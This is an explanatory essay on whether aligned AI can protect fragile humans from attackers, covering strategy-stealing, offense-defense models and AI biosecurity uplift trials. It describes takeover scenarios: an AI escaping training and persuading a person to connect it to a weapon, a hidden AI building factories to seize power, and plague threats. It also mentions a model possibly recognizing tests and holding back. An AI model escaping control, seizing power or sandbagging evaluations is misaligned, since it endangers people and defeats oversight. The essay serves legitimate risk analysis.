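# Whether Protecting Fragile Humans Takes More Than Well-Behaved AI

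## The claim that aligned AI cannot keep people safe by itself

Researchers in AI alignment try to build AI that does what people want. Much writing about the dangers of advanced AI concerns the possibility that they will fail and that powerful systems will pursue goals nobody chose. But people could still be in danger if alignment succeeds. Human bodies and minds are easy to damage, and an attacker trying to kill people does not share the defender's task of keeping them alive. Someone with a loyal and highly capable AI could therefore still lose to an attacker whose AI is no better.

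Suppose that people with aligned AI hold 99% of the world's resources, and an AI with a goal unrelated to human welfare, such as making paperclips, controls the other 1%. The people's AI systems are as capable as the rival, but the rival can threaten to release an engineered plague. A plague would not harm paperclips, so the people cannot make the same threat in return. The 99-to-1 split and the plague both come from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. His essay *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) also gives a reason to think that the people would normally keep their lead.

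"Aligned" has a narrow meaning in this argument. Christiano (2018), in *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, calls an AI aligned with its operator when it is trying to do what the operator wants. The definition covers motive but not knowledge or skill. An assistant who buys apples for an employer who prefers oranges is aligned but mistaken, and an aligned AI could likewise overlook a disastrous side effect. In the discussion under the 2019 essay, Christiano added that by "wants" he means what a person would prefer on reflection. For instance, people want to stay in control of their situation even when they cannot tell whether they are in control. An aligned AI therefore tries to do what the people it serves want, both on reflection and in the moment.

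The definition also leaves open whom the AI serves, so an AI aligned with a murderer would help with murder. Wei Dai, a critic in the same discussion, pointed out that some people want to kill everyone, for example to end suffering, and could build AI to do it. Christiano agreed that people who want a barren universe have an advantage. The dangerous 1% could therefore be people with obedient AIs, not just AIs that are out of control.

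### Why a majority might expect to keep its share

The case for optimism starts from a theorem in Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for coalitions in unit-sum games*. In the game, every player picks an action and then receives a share of a fixed prize. No share is negative, and the shares add up to 1. The shares may also depend on some fact about the world that nobody knows in advance. The game is symmetric, which means that players who swapped actions would swap shares. Taylor proves that, for any whole number *k* above 1, a coalition with at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the players can secure at least that fraction of the prize on average, whatever the unknown fact turns out to be. The coalition must know how its opponents choose their actions.

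To prove this, let *k* be 100, so that the coalition has 99% of the players. The coalition splits into 99 groups, each the size of the opposing side, and each group independently chooses its actions by the same rule as the opponents. The game now has 100 identical groups, so by symmetry they all expect the same share. Since the shares cannot add up to more than 1, the opponents can expect at most 1/100, and the rest goes to the coalition. The 99 groups don't need to share secrets with one another, which helps because a small group could probably spy on a large coalition more easily than the reverse.

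This guarantee is modest. The majority can count on roughly the share it started with, and smaller majorities on less than that. A coalition with 60% of the players, for example, is guaranteed only half the prize. A commenter on Taylor's essay showed that the bound cannot be improved, since in some symmetric games a coalition with nearly two-thirds of the players gets no more than half. Taylor also saw a difficulty in applying the proof to real life. The best way for an agent to gain resources depends on its situation, and a rule like "mine this hill" is useless to an agent somewhere else. The groups would have to copy how their opponents turn a situation into a plan, and Taylor left open how anyone could infer that from another agent's behavior.

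For the argument to work outside the model, what Christiano called the strategy-stealing assumption has to be true. The assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to gain influence over the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans with aligned AI has an equally effective counterpart. The humans' strategy has to give them flexible influence, meaning resources and power whose use they can decide later, because people, unlike a paperclip-making AI, have not yet worked out what they want from the long-run future.

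"Stealing" is a term from game theory. In Christiano's account, the aligned AI runs whatever search its rival used to find a plan, rather than watching the rival and copying its moves.

The assumption looks sound for money. An aligned AI can make the same trades as an unaligned one, and the only difference is who gets the profits. Christiano thinks most other ways of gathering resources work similarly. Alliances are a little harder to copy, because an agent may prefer partners who share its values, and a rival can do the same only if its own values are at least as common. Some maneuvers cannot be copied at all. Christiano's example is a parliament whose obscure rules happen to favor one set of values, where the only remedy may be the power to set up a different parliament.

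*A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* illustrates the same reasoning with a hedge fund. A manager with $1 million accidentally hands $100,000 to a competitor. If the manager splits the remaining money into nine funds of $100,000 and runs each the way the competitor does, the nine together should keep about 90% of the total. The plan fails if the competitor's method is secret or depends on machine-learning engineers the manager lacks, and the gap then compounds. In the essay's example, the competitor triples its money every year while the manager doubles theirs. At those rates, an AI that began with 1% of the world's wealth would own more than half of it within twelve years.

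Aligned AI therefore has to be competitive, meaning about as capable and cheap as AI whose makers took less care. Otherwise, aligned AI would gradually lose its majority even without an attack.

### Where fragility breaks the copy

Christiano's essay lists eleven ways the assumption could fail. The first, which he thinks is the most important, is failure to align AI at all. The fourth is human fragility, meaning that human bodies, minds and life support may be easier to damage than what an attacker must protect.

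An AI that serves people has two reasons to keep them alive. They don't want to die, and they need time and safety to work out what they want and tell the AI. Christiano traces the AI's vulnerability to the second reason. "Do what this human wants" is a simple instruction only while the AI can consult that human. An attacker who kills the human removes both the beneficiary and the content of the AI's goal, and one who manipulates the human can leave the AI working faithfully toward something the human would never have chosen. An AI built to make paperclips has neither weakness, because its goal doesn't depend on a living person to interpret it.

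Each of the 99 groups can copy a rival that trades stocks, but copying a rival that threatens a plague would not help, because a group that built the same pathogen would only have made a second weapon against its own members. *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* argues that an AI's power might increase if every human died, while humanity's could not. Splitting into groups does not help either. Taylor's groups compete separately, each with its own share to win or lose, but a contagious disease that starts in one group can reach the other 98, so the attacker does not need a separate plague for each group.

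The threat of extinction also undermines the assumption that the prize is fixed. Lukas Finnveden, who sorted Christiano's eleven failures into types in the discussion, observed that Taylor's theorem applies to games in which one side's loss is another's gain, but extinction destroys value outright. Someone who can credibly threaten extinction can use the threat to bargain, and Finnveden expected the results to be unpredictable. The 99% might hand over a good part of what they own to an AI that never releases anything. He also noted that a small group has less reason than a large one to help keep the risk of extinction down, though it benefits just as much from everyone else's efforts.

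One possible reply, suggested by the essay with the hedge fund, is that people might copy the patterns of thought that would lead an AI to a way to kill everyone, without carrying out the plan. This would surely be useful, because defenders who foresaw the pathogen could begin work on a vaccine. But thinking of the same attack doesn't guarantee that the vaccine would be cheap enough or ready early enough. That would depend on the offense-defense balance, which is how much an attack costs compared with the defense that would defeat it. *AI offense-defense balance in a multipolar world* finds that this balance varies between domains and remains uncertain overall. It concludes that a world with many powerful AI systems may face an existential threat even after a technical solution to alignment.

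Christiano notes that machines depend on a great deal of complicated infrastructure, which could be a greater or smaller liability than humanity's dependence on ecosystems. A paperclip-maker needs chips and electricity, and a majority that controls most of the world's industry could threaten to cut it off. That threat might deter an AI that wants to go on existing, but not an attacker who is content to perish with everyone else. The people in the example also run their own AI on chips and electricity, so they have the machines' weakness in addition to the biological one. Christiano mentions the drastic option of putting some people into cold storage and reviving them later, but says it will almost certainly not be necessary.

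### Stopping a rival without copying it

Despite this, Christiano kept the assumption. He admitted that he had no clean argument for it, but proposed treating it as a plausible default and testing it by looking for ways it could fail. A poll on the forum that hosts the essay asked readers for the probability that the assumption is a good enough approximation to act on. Of the 23 people whose answers appear, 18 put it below 50%, and the median was 28%. The group is small and self-selected, so the poll is better evidence of how contested the idea is than of whether it is right.

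Rohin Shah, summarizing Christiano's essay, described copying as the least that people with 99% of the resources could do. In practice they could do better, for instance by coordinating to shut down any unaligned AI. Another of Taylor's theorems gives a toy version of this. In the game she constructs, the whole prize goes to the players who choose the most popular of *k* actions. A majority can secretly pick one action at random and have all its members play it. Each outsider then has a 1 in *k* chance of guessing correctly, so with enough actions the outsiders get almost nothing. Unlike copying, this strategy requires the majority to coordinate and keep a secret.

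This is probably the better answer for the plague. People with nearly all the world's laboratories, investigators and computers have a fair chance of finding a hidden pathogen project, though they must find it before the release, and they gain nothing by building one to match. But shutting down somebody else's AI is coercion, which goes beyond having a well-behaved AI of one's own, even if aligned AI does the detective work. Christiano's optimism about the 99% is therefore compatible with the claim that aligned AI cannot keep people safe by itself, because on Shah's reading part of their safety would come from using their majority to restrain others.

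### What counts as a restriction

Restrictions beyond the AI's behavior are rules that bind other actors, or changes to people themselves. An AI behaves well when it refuses to design a pathogen or warns its owner about a fraudulent message. A law that forbids laboratories to sell certain genetic material without a license is a further restriction, and it applies even to people whose own AI has done nothing wrong.

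Hardening complements good conduct by AI. It means making targets harder to harm, for example through cleaner air, secure software or faster vaccines, without restricting anyone's capabilities. *You don't understand the offense-defense balance* compares hardening with restriction in the case of benchtop DNA synthesizers, which let a laboratory make its own DNA. Regulating the machines' safety features is hard. If everyone had ready access to vaccines and treatments, an attacker would find it much harder to cause a pandemic, whatever machines were on sale. A commenter on *Vitalik's response to AI 2027* called hardening armoring the sheep, as opposed to hunting down the wolves. The commenter prefers armor where it is possible, but doubts that it always is. Societies catch murderers, for example, because nobody could give the whole population body armor good enough to make murder impossible.

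Where armor is not enough, three remedies remain. Capability limits are rules or technical measures that keep dangerous knowledge, tools or materials from most actors. Preemptive policing monitors for attacks in preparation and stops them before they begin. The third remedy is to make people less fragile, by strengthening their bodies or, more radically, by uploading, which would mean running a person's mind as software from a detailed scan of the brain.

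### A conditional question

All of this assumes aligned AI, which nobody has yet achieved. Shah accepted that a 99% majority with aligned AI would probably keep its position, but he was puzzled about how the world would get there. If alignment failed and companies deployed the systems anyway, he expected unaligned AI to end up with most of the resources. He thought the 99-to-1 split was possible if people had mostly solved alignment and somebody then built an unaligned system by accident or out of malice.

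The leading companies do not yet have aligned AI. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report from November, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two firms. These sources said that many employees no longer believe the strongest internal models can be released safely, and that researchers have no technical solution for controlling them. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that the hardest safety work was still ahead and that it might slow down or hold back, even to its own disadvantage. Two months earlier, Fortune (2026) reported that a researcher who resigned from Anthropic had warned that nobody yet knows how to align such systems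 reliably, and that existing techniques can only "nudge" them toward behaving better.

The question about human fragility is what would still need to be done to protect people if alignment work succeeded, and they had AI that served them faithfully and was as capable as anyone else's.

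## Estimating whether defenders with aligned AI can hold

How much would remain to be done depends on who might attack and how often an attack would succeed. The attacker could be the paperclip-maker, a person giving orders to an obedient AI, or a government, and a defense that works against one may be useless against another.

### Who would attack

In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (2024), Seth Herd worries about the people who would control aligned AI. He expects the first highly capable AI systems to follow their owners' orders, because that looks easier than giving an AI good values of its own, and because the people who run AI projects tend to like power and prefer their own values to the average of everyone's. Such systems would then spread unless their first owners carried out a pivotal act, a decisive intervention that stops anyone else from building a rival. But if AI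 improves gradually, they would have to use fairly ordinary means, such as hacking competing projects and then monitoring the world for new ones. The attempt could fail or escalate into nuclear war.

If enough people own AIs, someone will eventually tell one to hide, secretly build automated factories, improve itself and take over. Herd compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the others, but here the game is played only once and more players keep joining. The first to attack probably wins, and is likely to be the least ethical player, because more ethical people hold back from orders that risk mass destruction. Herd's closest precedent for surviving such a standoff is nuclear deterrence, which has had only nine participants. He thinks the world could survive a handful of governments having superhuman AI, though not indefinitely.

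A commenter pointed out that two of these claims are in tension. If the first attack wins so easily, the first owners could also carry out a pivotal act, and the spread would never happen. Herd agreed that both require the same capabilities. After the discussion, he expected the first owners to attempt a pivotal act, even a risky one, but he still feared that scrupulous people would delay and let someone worse act first.

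Herd's argument also depends on the hidden AI outgrowing the visible ones. It starts out equal to them, and while it hides, it cannot openly buy chips or electricity. Secrecy would have to help it grow more than access to most of the world's industry helps the others. That could happen if law-abiding owners stop their systems from improving themselves and nobody stops the hidden one.

Herd's attacker wants to rule whatever is left, but Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, considers one who wants the world to end, such as a doomsday cult member who asks a superintelligent AI for a virus as contagious as measles and as lethal as Ebola. Aum Shinrikyo, a real Japanese cult, had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, some of them trained scientists, and its leaders set out to bring about the apocalypse they had predicted. According to a historian whom Nielsen cites, police found enough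 sarin, a nerve gas, to kill over four million people. The cult's attacks killed dozens.

Nielsen thinks the underlying danger is the power that advanced AI confers, whether people or the AI wield it, so keeping the AI under control does not remove the danger. He also expects any refusals that companies build into their systems to be unstable, because armies and some open-source developers will want systems without them. Refusals are also cheap to remove. Nielsen cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that a few hundred dollars of extra training made an open model far more helpful with pandemic agents. An AI aligned with the cultist would not refuse at all. Nielsen also argues that alignment work has probably increased the risk, because it makes AI easier to sell and so speeds up its development.

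Otto Barten reaches a similar conclusion about AI with goals of its own. In *AI Regulation May Be More Important Than AI Alignment For Existential Safety* (2023), he argues that people are safe only if nobody ever builds a dangerous AI, and that building a safe one does not by itself stop someone else from building a dangerous one. He sees three possible solutions: a pivotal act, lasting regulation of who may build advanced AI, or a world in which defense reliably beats offense. He puts regulation first because he doubts that anyone will carry out a pivotal act in time and bets that offense will win. He admits that the odds are hard to quantify and does not try to measure the balance between offense and defense.

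An attacking government would have laboratories, an army and time, and it could train an AI that refuses no request. It would also have cities and citizens to lose, so it may be much easier to deter.

### What a majority can buy

The people defending themselves would have most of the world's resources, and some writers expect this to be enough. Boaz Barak, in *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* (2025), holds that humanity can survive an unaligned superintelligence, though he deliberately states his points without caveats. *Success without dignity* suggests that aligning AI of roughly human ability could be cheap and easy, in which case aligned systems might greatly outnumber misaligned ones, but it allows that alignment could also be extremely hard. A commenter on Barak's essay argued that a world where even a small fraction of AIs is misaligned will always need some detection.

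A commenter on Barten's essay made the more modest claim that even one aligned AI could help detect and prevent dangerous ones. Barten replied that preventing people from building AI would usually be against their will, and that only a state could do it legally. The help would then take the form of regulation, which Barten had asked for.

Nielsen calls a broader version of this reply the best one available to skeptics. It holds that humanity already has institutions for dealing with dangerous technology, including police, intelligence agencies and controls on laboratory equipment, and that they would have superintelligent help. He thinks this will work well in the short term, but he doubts whether institutions can keep up when a technology arrives suddenly. Even experts can fail to anticipate one, as when Admiral William Leahy, speaking as an expert in explosives, told President Truman that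 the atomic bomb would never go off.

Defenders who own most of the world's resources also may not be able to use them. *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (Byrnes, 2022) lists people's distrust of good AI as one reason it might fail to protect them. A city may not want to hand its power grid even to a well-meaning AI. In a July 2025 essay on the offense-defense balance, Otto and Martin add that aligned AI has to obey the law because its owners do, while a hostile AI can rob banks and break into other people's servers. Obeying the law does bring defenders public trust and the cooperation of the authorities.

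All of this makes a resource majority valuable, and Barten seems too quick to expect offense to win without some account of what the majority could do with its resources. But even a large majority doesn't guarantee a successful defense, because an attacker only has to defeat the defenses that stand in the way of one attack.

### Measuring the balance

The usual measure is the offense-defense balance, the ratio of the attacker's costs to the defender's. If an attacker must spend $3 million to defeat a defense that cost $1 million, the balance is 3:1, which favors the defender. A rich majority can hold even when the balance favors the attacker, as it does at 1:3. Suppose the people with 99% of the world's wealth spend 5% of it on defense, and an attacker with the other 1% spends everything. The defenders outspend the attacker by nearly five to one, so they could hold even if it took more than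 four dollars to stop each dollar of attack.

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) point out in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* that a fixed ratio assumes that if $3 million just beats $1 million, then $6 million just beats $2 million. They replace the ratio with a function that gives the attacker's expected success based on how much each side has invested. The balance can then shift as both sides spend more, even if the ratio of their spending stays the same.

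In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of software flaws, an attacker and a defender search a program independently, and the attacker can use only the flaws the defender has missed. Suppose the program has 10 flaws. If the attacker finds *A* of them and the defender finds *D*, the attacker can expect *A* × (10 − *D*)/10 usable flaws. That is 1.6 when each side finds two, 2.5 when each finds five, 1.6 again when each finds eight, and zero when each finds all ten. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling. They also find it in a model of ground invasions, where small armies leave gaps in a front and large ones can fill them.

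They give four conditions that together produce the pattern. A fully defended point must be safe. With enough investment, the defender must be able to cover every point. With less investment, there must be gaps the attacker can exploit. Finally, the attack as a whole must fail if it fails at every point, and achieve some real success if it succeeds at any one point.

Missile defense probably does not meet the condition about covering every point. Suppose a ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile, and each interceptor works 90% of the time. On average, one missile out of 10 gets through, and 100 out of 1,000 do, even though the ship has also fired 1,000 interceptors. To avoid this, the ship would need something like a solid wall of interceptors, which would get in one another's way. The attacker therefore keeps gaining an advantage as both sides grow.

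Garfinkel and Dafoe leave pathogens to future work, although pathogens matter most for human fragility. The defender's chances depend heavily on whether it has to cover every pathogen that someone could design or every route by which a pathogen can enter a body. No defender is likely to develop a separate vaccine for each possible pathogen, but there are far fewer routes of entry. *An AI defense-offense symmetry thesis* uses logic to make the general point that a defender can ensure no hole exists without inspecting every possible one, even though an attacker has to show only that one exists. For example, programmers can prove mathematically that software is free of whole categories of flaw without knowing how anyone would exploit them.

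The same essay argues that defensive AI needs broadly all the capabilities of the AI it defends against, so weak AI cannot protect people from strong AI. That is another reason aligned AI has to be competitive.

Even if defense eventually wins, people have to live through the period before it does. In *The End-State Fallacy* (2026), Dan Lahav argues that AI is currently scaling up cyberattacks faster than cyberdefense, whichever side it favors in the long run. Lahav runs Irregular, an AI security company that stands to benefit from this warning. Still, the claim fits the first half of Garfinkel and Dafoe's curve, and an attacker could exploit one flaw in a critical system long before defenders find all ten.

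A more basic objection is that no single offense-defense balance exists. Garfinkel and Dafoe themselves prefer to speak of "an" offense-defense balance, defined for a particular objective, form of conflict and set of actors. *You don't understand the offense-defense balance* illustrates this with invented countries. One must outspend its neighbor three to one to seize half of the neighbor's territory, but only has to match the neighbor's spending to seize all of it, because the neighbor's small population cannot defend everything. A modest improvement in the defense of half the country might persuade the attacker to try to seize the whole country.

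*Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (Corsi, Kilian and Mallah, 2024) argues that the same AI system can favor attackers in one domain and defenders in another. It also argues that AI generally tilts toward offense, since exploiting an existing weakness usually takes less coordination than defending everything. That tendency is plausible, but an average across domains would be of little use to somebody facing a plague.

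History offers limited reassurance that defenders can hold. Tabarrok argued that the offense-defense balance rarely changes, relying partly on a graph of deaths in conflict that shows no long-run trend. Cullen O'Keefe's reply, *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"*, accepts that the lack of a trend suggests some kind of stability, but objects that deaths do not measure the balance because they also depend on other factors, such as how often people choose to fight. A weapon that nobody has used does not affect the graph, even if it would be very hard to stop.

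### A model with a thousand actors

A toy model with invented numbers can illustrate how much a given defense helps. Suppose 1,000 actors have the means to attempt an attack that could kill everyone. Each has a 0.1% chance of trying in any year, so there is one attempt a year on average. Defenses defeat 99% of serious attempts, a share we call the stop rate.

Each actor then has a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of succeeding. Over 50 years, 1,000 actors get 50,000 such chances, so the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − 0.00001)^50,000, or about 39%.

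To reduce this to 1% through better defense alone, defenders would have to stop 99.98% of attempts, letting through one in 5,000 instead of one in 100. With only 10 actors, the original 99% defense would reduce the risk to 0.5%.

This supports limiting who has dangerous capabilities, but less strongly than it seems to, because in the model, halving the number of actors does almost exactly as much good as halving the share of attacks that get through. The arithmetic doesn't show which of the two is cheaper or easier to live with, but it does show that a defense can sound excellent and still be inadequate against many attackers over a long time.

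It would also be hard to know that a defense was this good. Defenders would have to see about 15,000 attempts in a row fail to be 95% confident, from experience alone, that it stops 99.98% of attempts. At one attempt a year, that would take about 15,000 years, so they would have to rely on tests and on an understanding of why the defense works.

The past is also a poor guide to the stop rate because attacks can fail through the attackers' own mistakes. Aum Shinrikyo, for example, failed to kill millions partly because it carried out its attacks badly. Anyone who counts those failures as successes for the defense will overestimate how well defenders would do against a cult with expert help, which Nielsen worries AI would provide.

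The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Assumption | Chance of catastrophe in 50 years |
|---|---|
| Original model | 39% |
| 99.98% stop rate | 1% |
| 10 actors | 0.5% |
| 10 actors remain, but they made all the attempts | 39% |
| 1% chance of a flaw that lets every attack through; otherwise none succeed | 1% |
| 90% stop rate for five years, then 99.9% | 42% |
| Yearly risk falls by 10% every year | 9.5% |
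| Number of actors doubles every ten years | 99% |
| Only one successful attack in ten is catastrophic | 5% |

The benefit of having fewer actors depends on which ones lose access. If 10 determined people out of 1,000 make all the attempts, a rule that removes access only for the other 990 prevents no attempts. The model treats everyone as equally dangerous, but real rules may work best on people who were never going to attack.

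It also treats attacks as independent, so that 50 attempts are 50 separate tests of the defense. If all the attacks depend on the same flaw, they are closer to one test, and the risk can be much lower at the same average stop rate. Dependence can also raise the risk, since a successful attack might inspire imitators, or a leaked set of instructions might enable hundreds of people to try in the same month.

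Constant rates are probably the least realistic assumption. In the version where defenses stop 90% of attacks for five years and 99.9% afterward, nearly all the danger falls in the first five years, so good defenses that arrive late would miss most of it. The spread that Herd expects would raise the risk, as the version with a growing number of actors shows. But defenders adapt. *A theory of equilibrium in the offense-defense balance* compares them to a plastics manufacturer when the price of oil rises from $100 to $200. If vegetable oil would work for $150, the manufacturer buys that instead. People facing a cheaper attack may likewise lose less than it seems to threaten by changing their habits. Adapting limits the damage only if a substitute exists and they notice the attack in time to switch.

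If the yearly risk starts at 1% and falls by 10% each year, the total risk stays below 10% however long the world lasts. If the yearly risk stays at 1%, the total passes 60% within a century. So in the long run, whether defenses keep improving matters more than how good they are at the start, provided that people survive the early years.

Finally, the model treats a single successful attack as total defeat. That fits a plague that kills everyone, but not one that doctors contain after the first thousand deaths. Most of the case for hardening is that a defense may make an attack survivable even if it fails to prevent it.

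### Whether losing one domain means losing everything

Otto and Martin give a reason to think that good defenses in most areas will not be enough. Under their "single domain theorem", the whole defense fails if attackers can win in any one domain where winning is enough for a takeover. For example, secure computers would not prevent a takeover if attackers could achieve one with a biological weapon alone.

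As stated, the theorem is true by definition. If winning in biology is sufficient for a takeover, and the attacker wins in biology, then the takeover succeeds. The theorem does not establish that winning in any one domain is sufficient, or that an attacker would win in such a domain. Otto and Martin think an extraordinarily deadly biological weapon might plausibly be enough, and they rate biology as strongly favoring offense at present, but they call their ratings speculative.

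The theorem gives a reason for caution about the Swiss cheese model, in which several imperfect layers of defense cover one another's holes. This works if an attacker has to get through every layer. With three independent layers that each stop 90% of attacks, only one attack in a thousand gets through. If the same three defenses instead guard three separate routes to catastrophe, and the attacker tries each route once, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 27%.

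A real attack may have to get through more layers of defense than the word "domain" suggests. In one of Otto and Martin's examples, an AI escapes from training, persuades a person to copy it onto a computer connected to a weapon of mass destruction, fires the weapon and threatens to do it again. Defenders could stop this by securing the training computers, training staff to resist persuasion, or disconnecting the weapon. Someone who wants to release a pathogen likewise has to design it, make it and spread it. Calling biology a sufficient domain assumes that the attacker has already overcome the obstacles at each step.

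Takeover and extinction also need separate tests. A plague might kill everyone and leave no one in power. That outcome would suit a cult, but not an aspiring dictator or an AI that still depended on people to run power stations. The theorem helps find the places where one failure would be enough. Whether a single plague would be enough depends on how many people it would infect, how many of them would die, and how soon a defense would arrive.

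### Threats, and attackers with something to lose

So far the model includes only attacks. Probably few people want humanity to end, but many might threaten to end it to extort money.

Suppose an attacker who owns 1% of the world's wealth threatens an attack that defenses would stop 99% of the time. If the majority values its survival no more than its possessions, avoiding a 1% chance of losing everything is worth about 1% of what it owns. Paying that much would nearly double the attacker's wealth. But people value their lives more than their possessions, so they might pay more, and the attacker could repeat the threat the next year. As with the plague in Christiano's example, the majority could not respond with the same kind of threat.

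Threats do have a drawback for the person making them. Unlike a surprise attack, a threat tells defenders that they have an enemy and gives them time to search. A majority with a firm reputation for refusing would also attract fewer threats. But it would have to keep refusing even when a threat looked real, which could be difficult for a majority made up of many countries and companies.

Deterrence works better against attackers who have something to lose. At a 99% stop rate, an attack is worth attempting only if the attacker would gain more than 99 times as much from success as it would lose from failure. Few attacks offer that much to a government that expects retaliation. Better defenses can therefore stop more of a government's attacks and also deter it from attempting as many. The thousand-actor model leaves out deterrence because it holds the number of attempts fixed.

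The risk that an attack will only partly succeed may also be enough to deter a government. Releasing a plague that might kill most of an enemy's population but leave survivors with working AI and weapons would be a terrible gamble for anyone who hoped to govern afterward. The risk of the disease spreading back to the attacker's own people can also be a deterrent, but defenses sometimes weaken it. In another example from *You don't understand the offense-defense balance*, a country builds impenetrable walls against invasion. One of its neighbors has long had contagious weapons but has never used them, for fear that the disease would return across the border, and the walls remove that fear.

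A moderate improvement in defense could leave rival governments worse off. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defense has a large advantage and worst when offense has a moderate one, because they must then pay for large arsenals and still fight large wars. A strong offensive advantage is less bad in the model because wars are shorter and smaller. That last result seems unlikely to apply to engineered plagues, since making them easier to produce would not make them smaller.

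None of this restrains someone who has nothing to lose. Aum's leaders expected their own members to be saved from a nuclear war that would destroy most of humanity, so the prospect of general ruin did not deter them. An unaligned AI that expects its developers to delete it could be equally reckless. Otto and Martin think it might attempt a takeover even with poor odds, because a small chance of winning is better than certain defeat. Defenders would have to stop either kind of attack or survive it.

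## Checking how far bodies can be protected without new restrictions

An engineered disease would suit an attacker with nothing to lose. The attacker wouldn't need an army, because victims infect one another, and the disease could keep killing after the police had caught whoever released it. It is therefore the main test of whether hardening is enough. The answer depends on how many people could carry out such an attack and how much protective technology would slow the disease once it was released.

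### Whether AI makes novices dangerous

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports what was then the largest public trial of AI help in a physical laboratory. The research organization Active Site recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI. The other 77 could use both the internet and the leading large language models of mid-2025, the systems behind chatbots, without the usual safety filters. Over eight weeks and 39 sessions, participants worked alone on five tasks that together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence.

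Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. This offers limited reassurance, because so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Even if AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. Experts and forecasters had expected 27% of the AI group and 12% of the others to finish.

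People with AI did tend to get further. A larger share of them reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4 (plausible range 0.74 to 2.62). So the models of 2025 probably helped novices a little and are unlikely to have tripled their chances.

Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, so one explanation for the result is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people pick up by watching and doing and which text conveys badly. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) offers another explanation, based on the participants' notebooks and chat transcripts. For one of the core tasks, the original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials,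 and only 12 of them succeeded. But many had also requested wrong materials, and only 29 ended up using a combination and a method that could have worked. Of those 29, 41% succeeded, so poor manual skill explains fewer of the failures than the original count suggested.

Some of the failures therefore began with bad advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes. Better advice might not have raised everyone to 41%, since those who spotted the errors may also have been the best at laboratory work. Even so, the trial is weak evidence about what a novice could do with models from late 2026.

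AI of about the same generation as in the Active Site trial helped novices much more with tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested 10 people from fields such as English and philosophy on written questions, and 47 people with scientific training on longer programming tasks. AI made the novices 4.16 times as accurate, according to the comparison of such trials in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026). Other trials in that comparison, including a laboratory study with eight people, found no clear benefit.

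The figures vary partly because the trials measured different things. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns against comparing them directly, since answering written questions is a different task from keeping cells alive. It also distinguishes types of attacker. AI gives lone novices information, but they still have to do the physical work. Organized groups can pool skills and equipment, and insiders can get around checks meant for outsiders. A government gains less relative to what it could already do, but a small improvement may matter more than it would for other attackers. Trials of novices therefore reveal little about a group like Aum Shinrikyo, which had trained scientists.

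*The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) goes further, arguing that inexperience offers little protection even against beginners, because the simplest kinds of misuse require only basic laboratory skills. The Active Site results support this for some skills but not others. Growing cells was easier than the researchers had expected, and more than half of the people without AI managed it, but the later tasks were harder.

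Newer trials have not settled the matter. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes one in which novices spent five hours writing a plan with either an early version of Reflection's Beam model or a competitor's model, Kimi K3. Reflection concluded that neither gave material help. But the groups were small, one participant's result was far from the rest, and comparing two models shows more about the difference between them than about what either adds to a web search. Reflection has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

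### What developers report about the newest models

*GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), by the biosecurity organization SecureBio, covers the model that OpenAI released on November 17. The model answered about 61% of a set of difficult questions drawn from virology research correctly, while experts with doctorates scored 21.6%. SecureBio saw no step change from the previous version, which scored only about three percentage points lower and did better on some other biology tests. The scores leave out questions the model refused to answer, so they measure what it knows, and a member of the public would get less out of it.

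OpenAI rates the model "High" for biological and chemical risk, one level below its top rating of "Critical". Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, doubts it deserves the top rating but is not confident, partly because the model may recognize tests and hold back. OpenAI also asked two leading experts in pandemic science to try to get ideas for new biological threats from a version without safeguards. They found that this version struggled to combine known concepts into anything novel, according to a passage Turner (2026) quotes in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*.

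Anthropic makes a similar distinction between known and new weapons. It treats Claude Mythos 5.1 as able to give people with basic technical training significant help with known chemical or biological weapons, but concluded that the model could not replace the rare specialists needed to design a new one. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside review, agrees that this is likely. It adds that the conclusion may depend on fewer than ten experts and that Anthropic has disclosed no independent check of it.

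The Atlantic Council's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) holds that language models can now give meaningful technical guidance throughout the process of engineering a pathogen. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) finds the evidence ambiguous and uneven across stages. Both could be right, since someone with good guidance at every stage could still get a lot wrong.

The number of people who could attempt an attack with a known disease is probably growing, but nobody has a good enough estimate to replace the invented figure of a thousand. If AI mostly helps with known diseases, defenders can at least prepare vaccines for the most likely ones. A government or a well-funded group could use a disease that isn't on that list, so the most valuable defenses work even when nobody knows which disease is coming.

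### Masks and cleaner air

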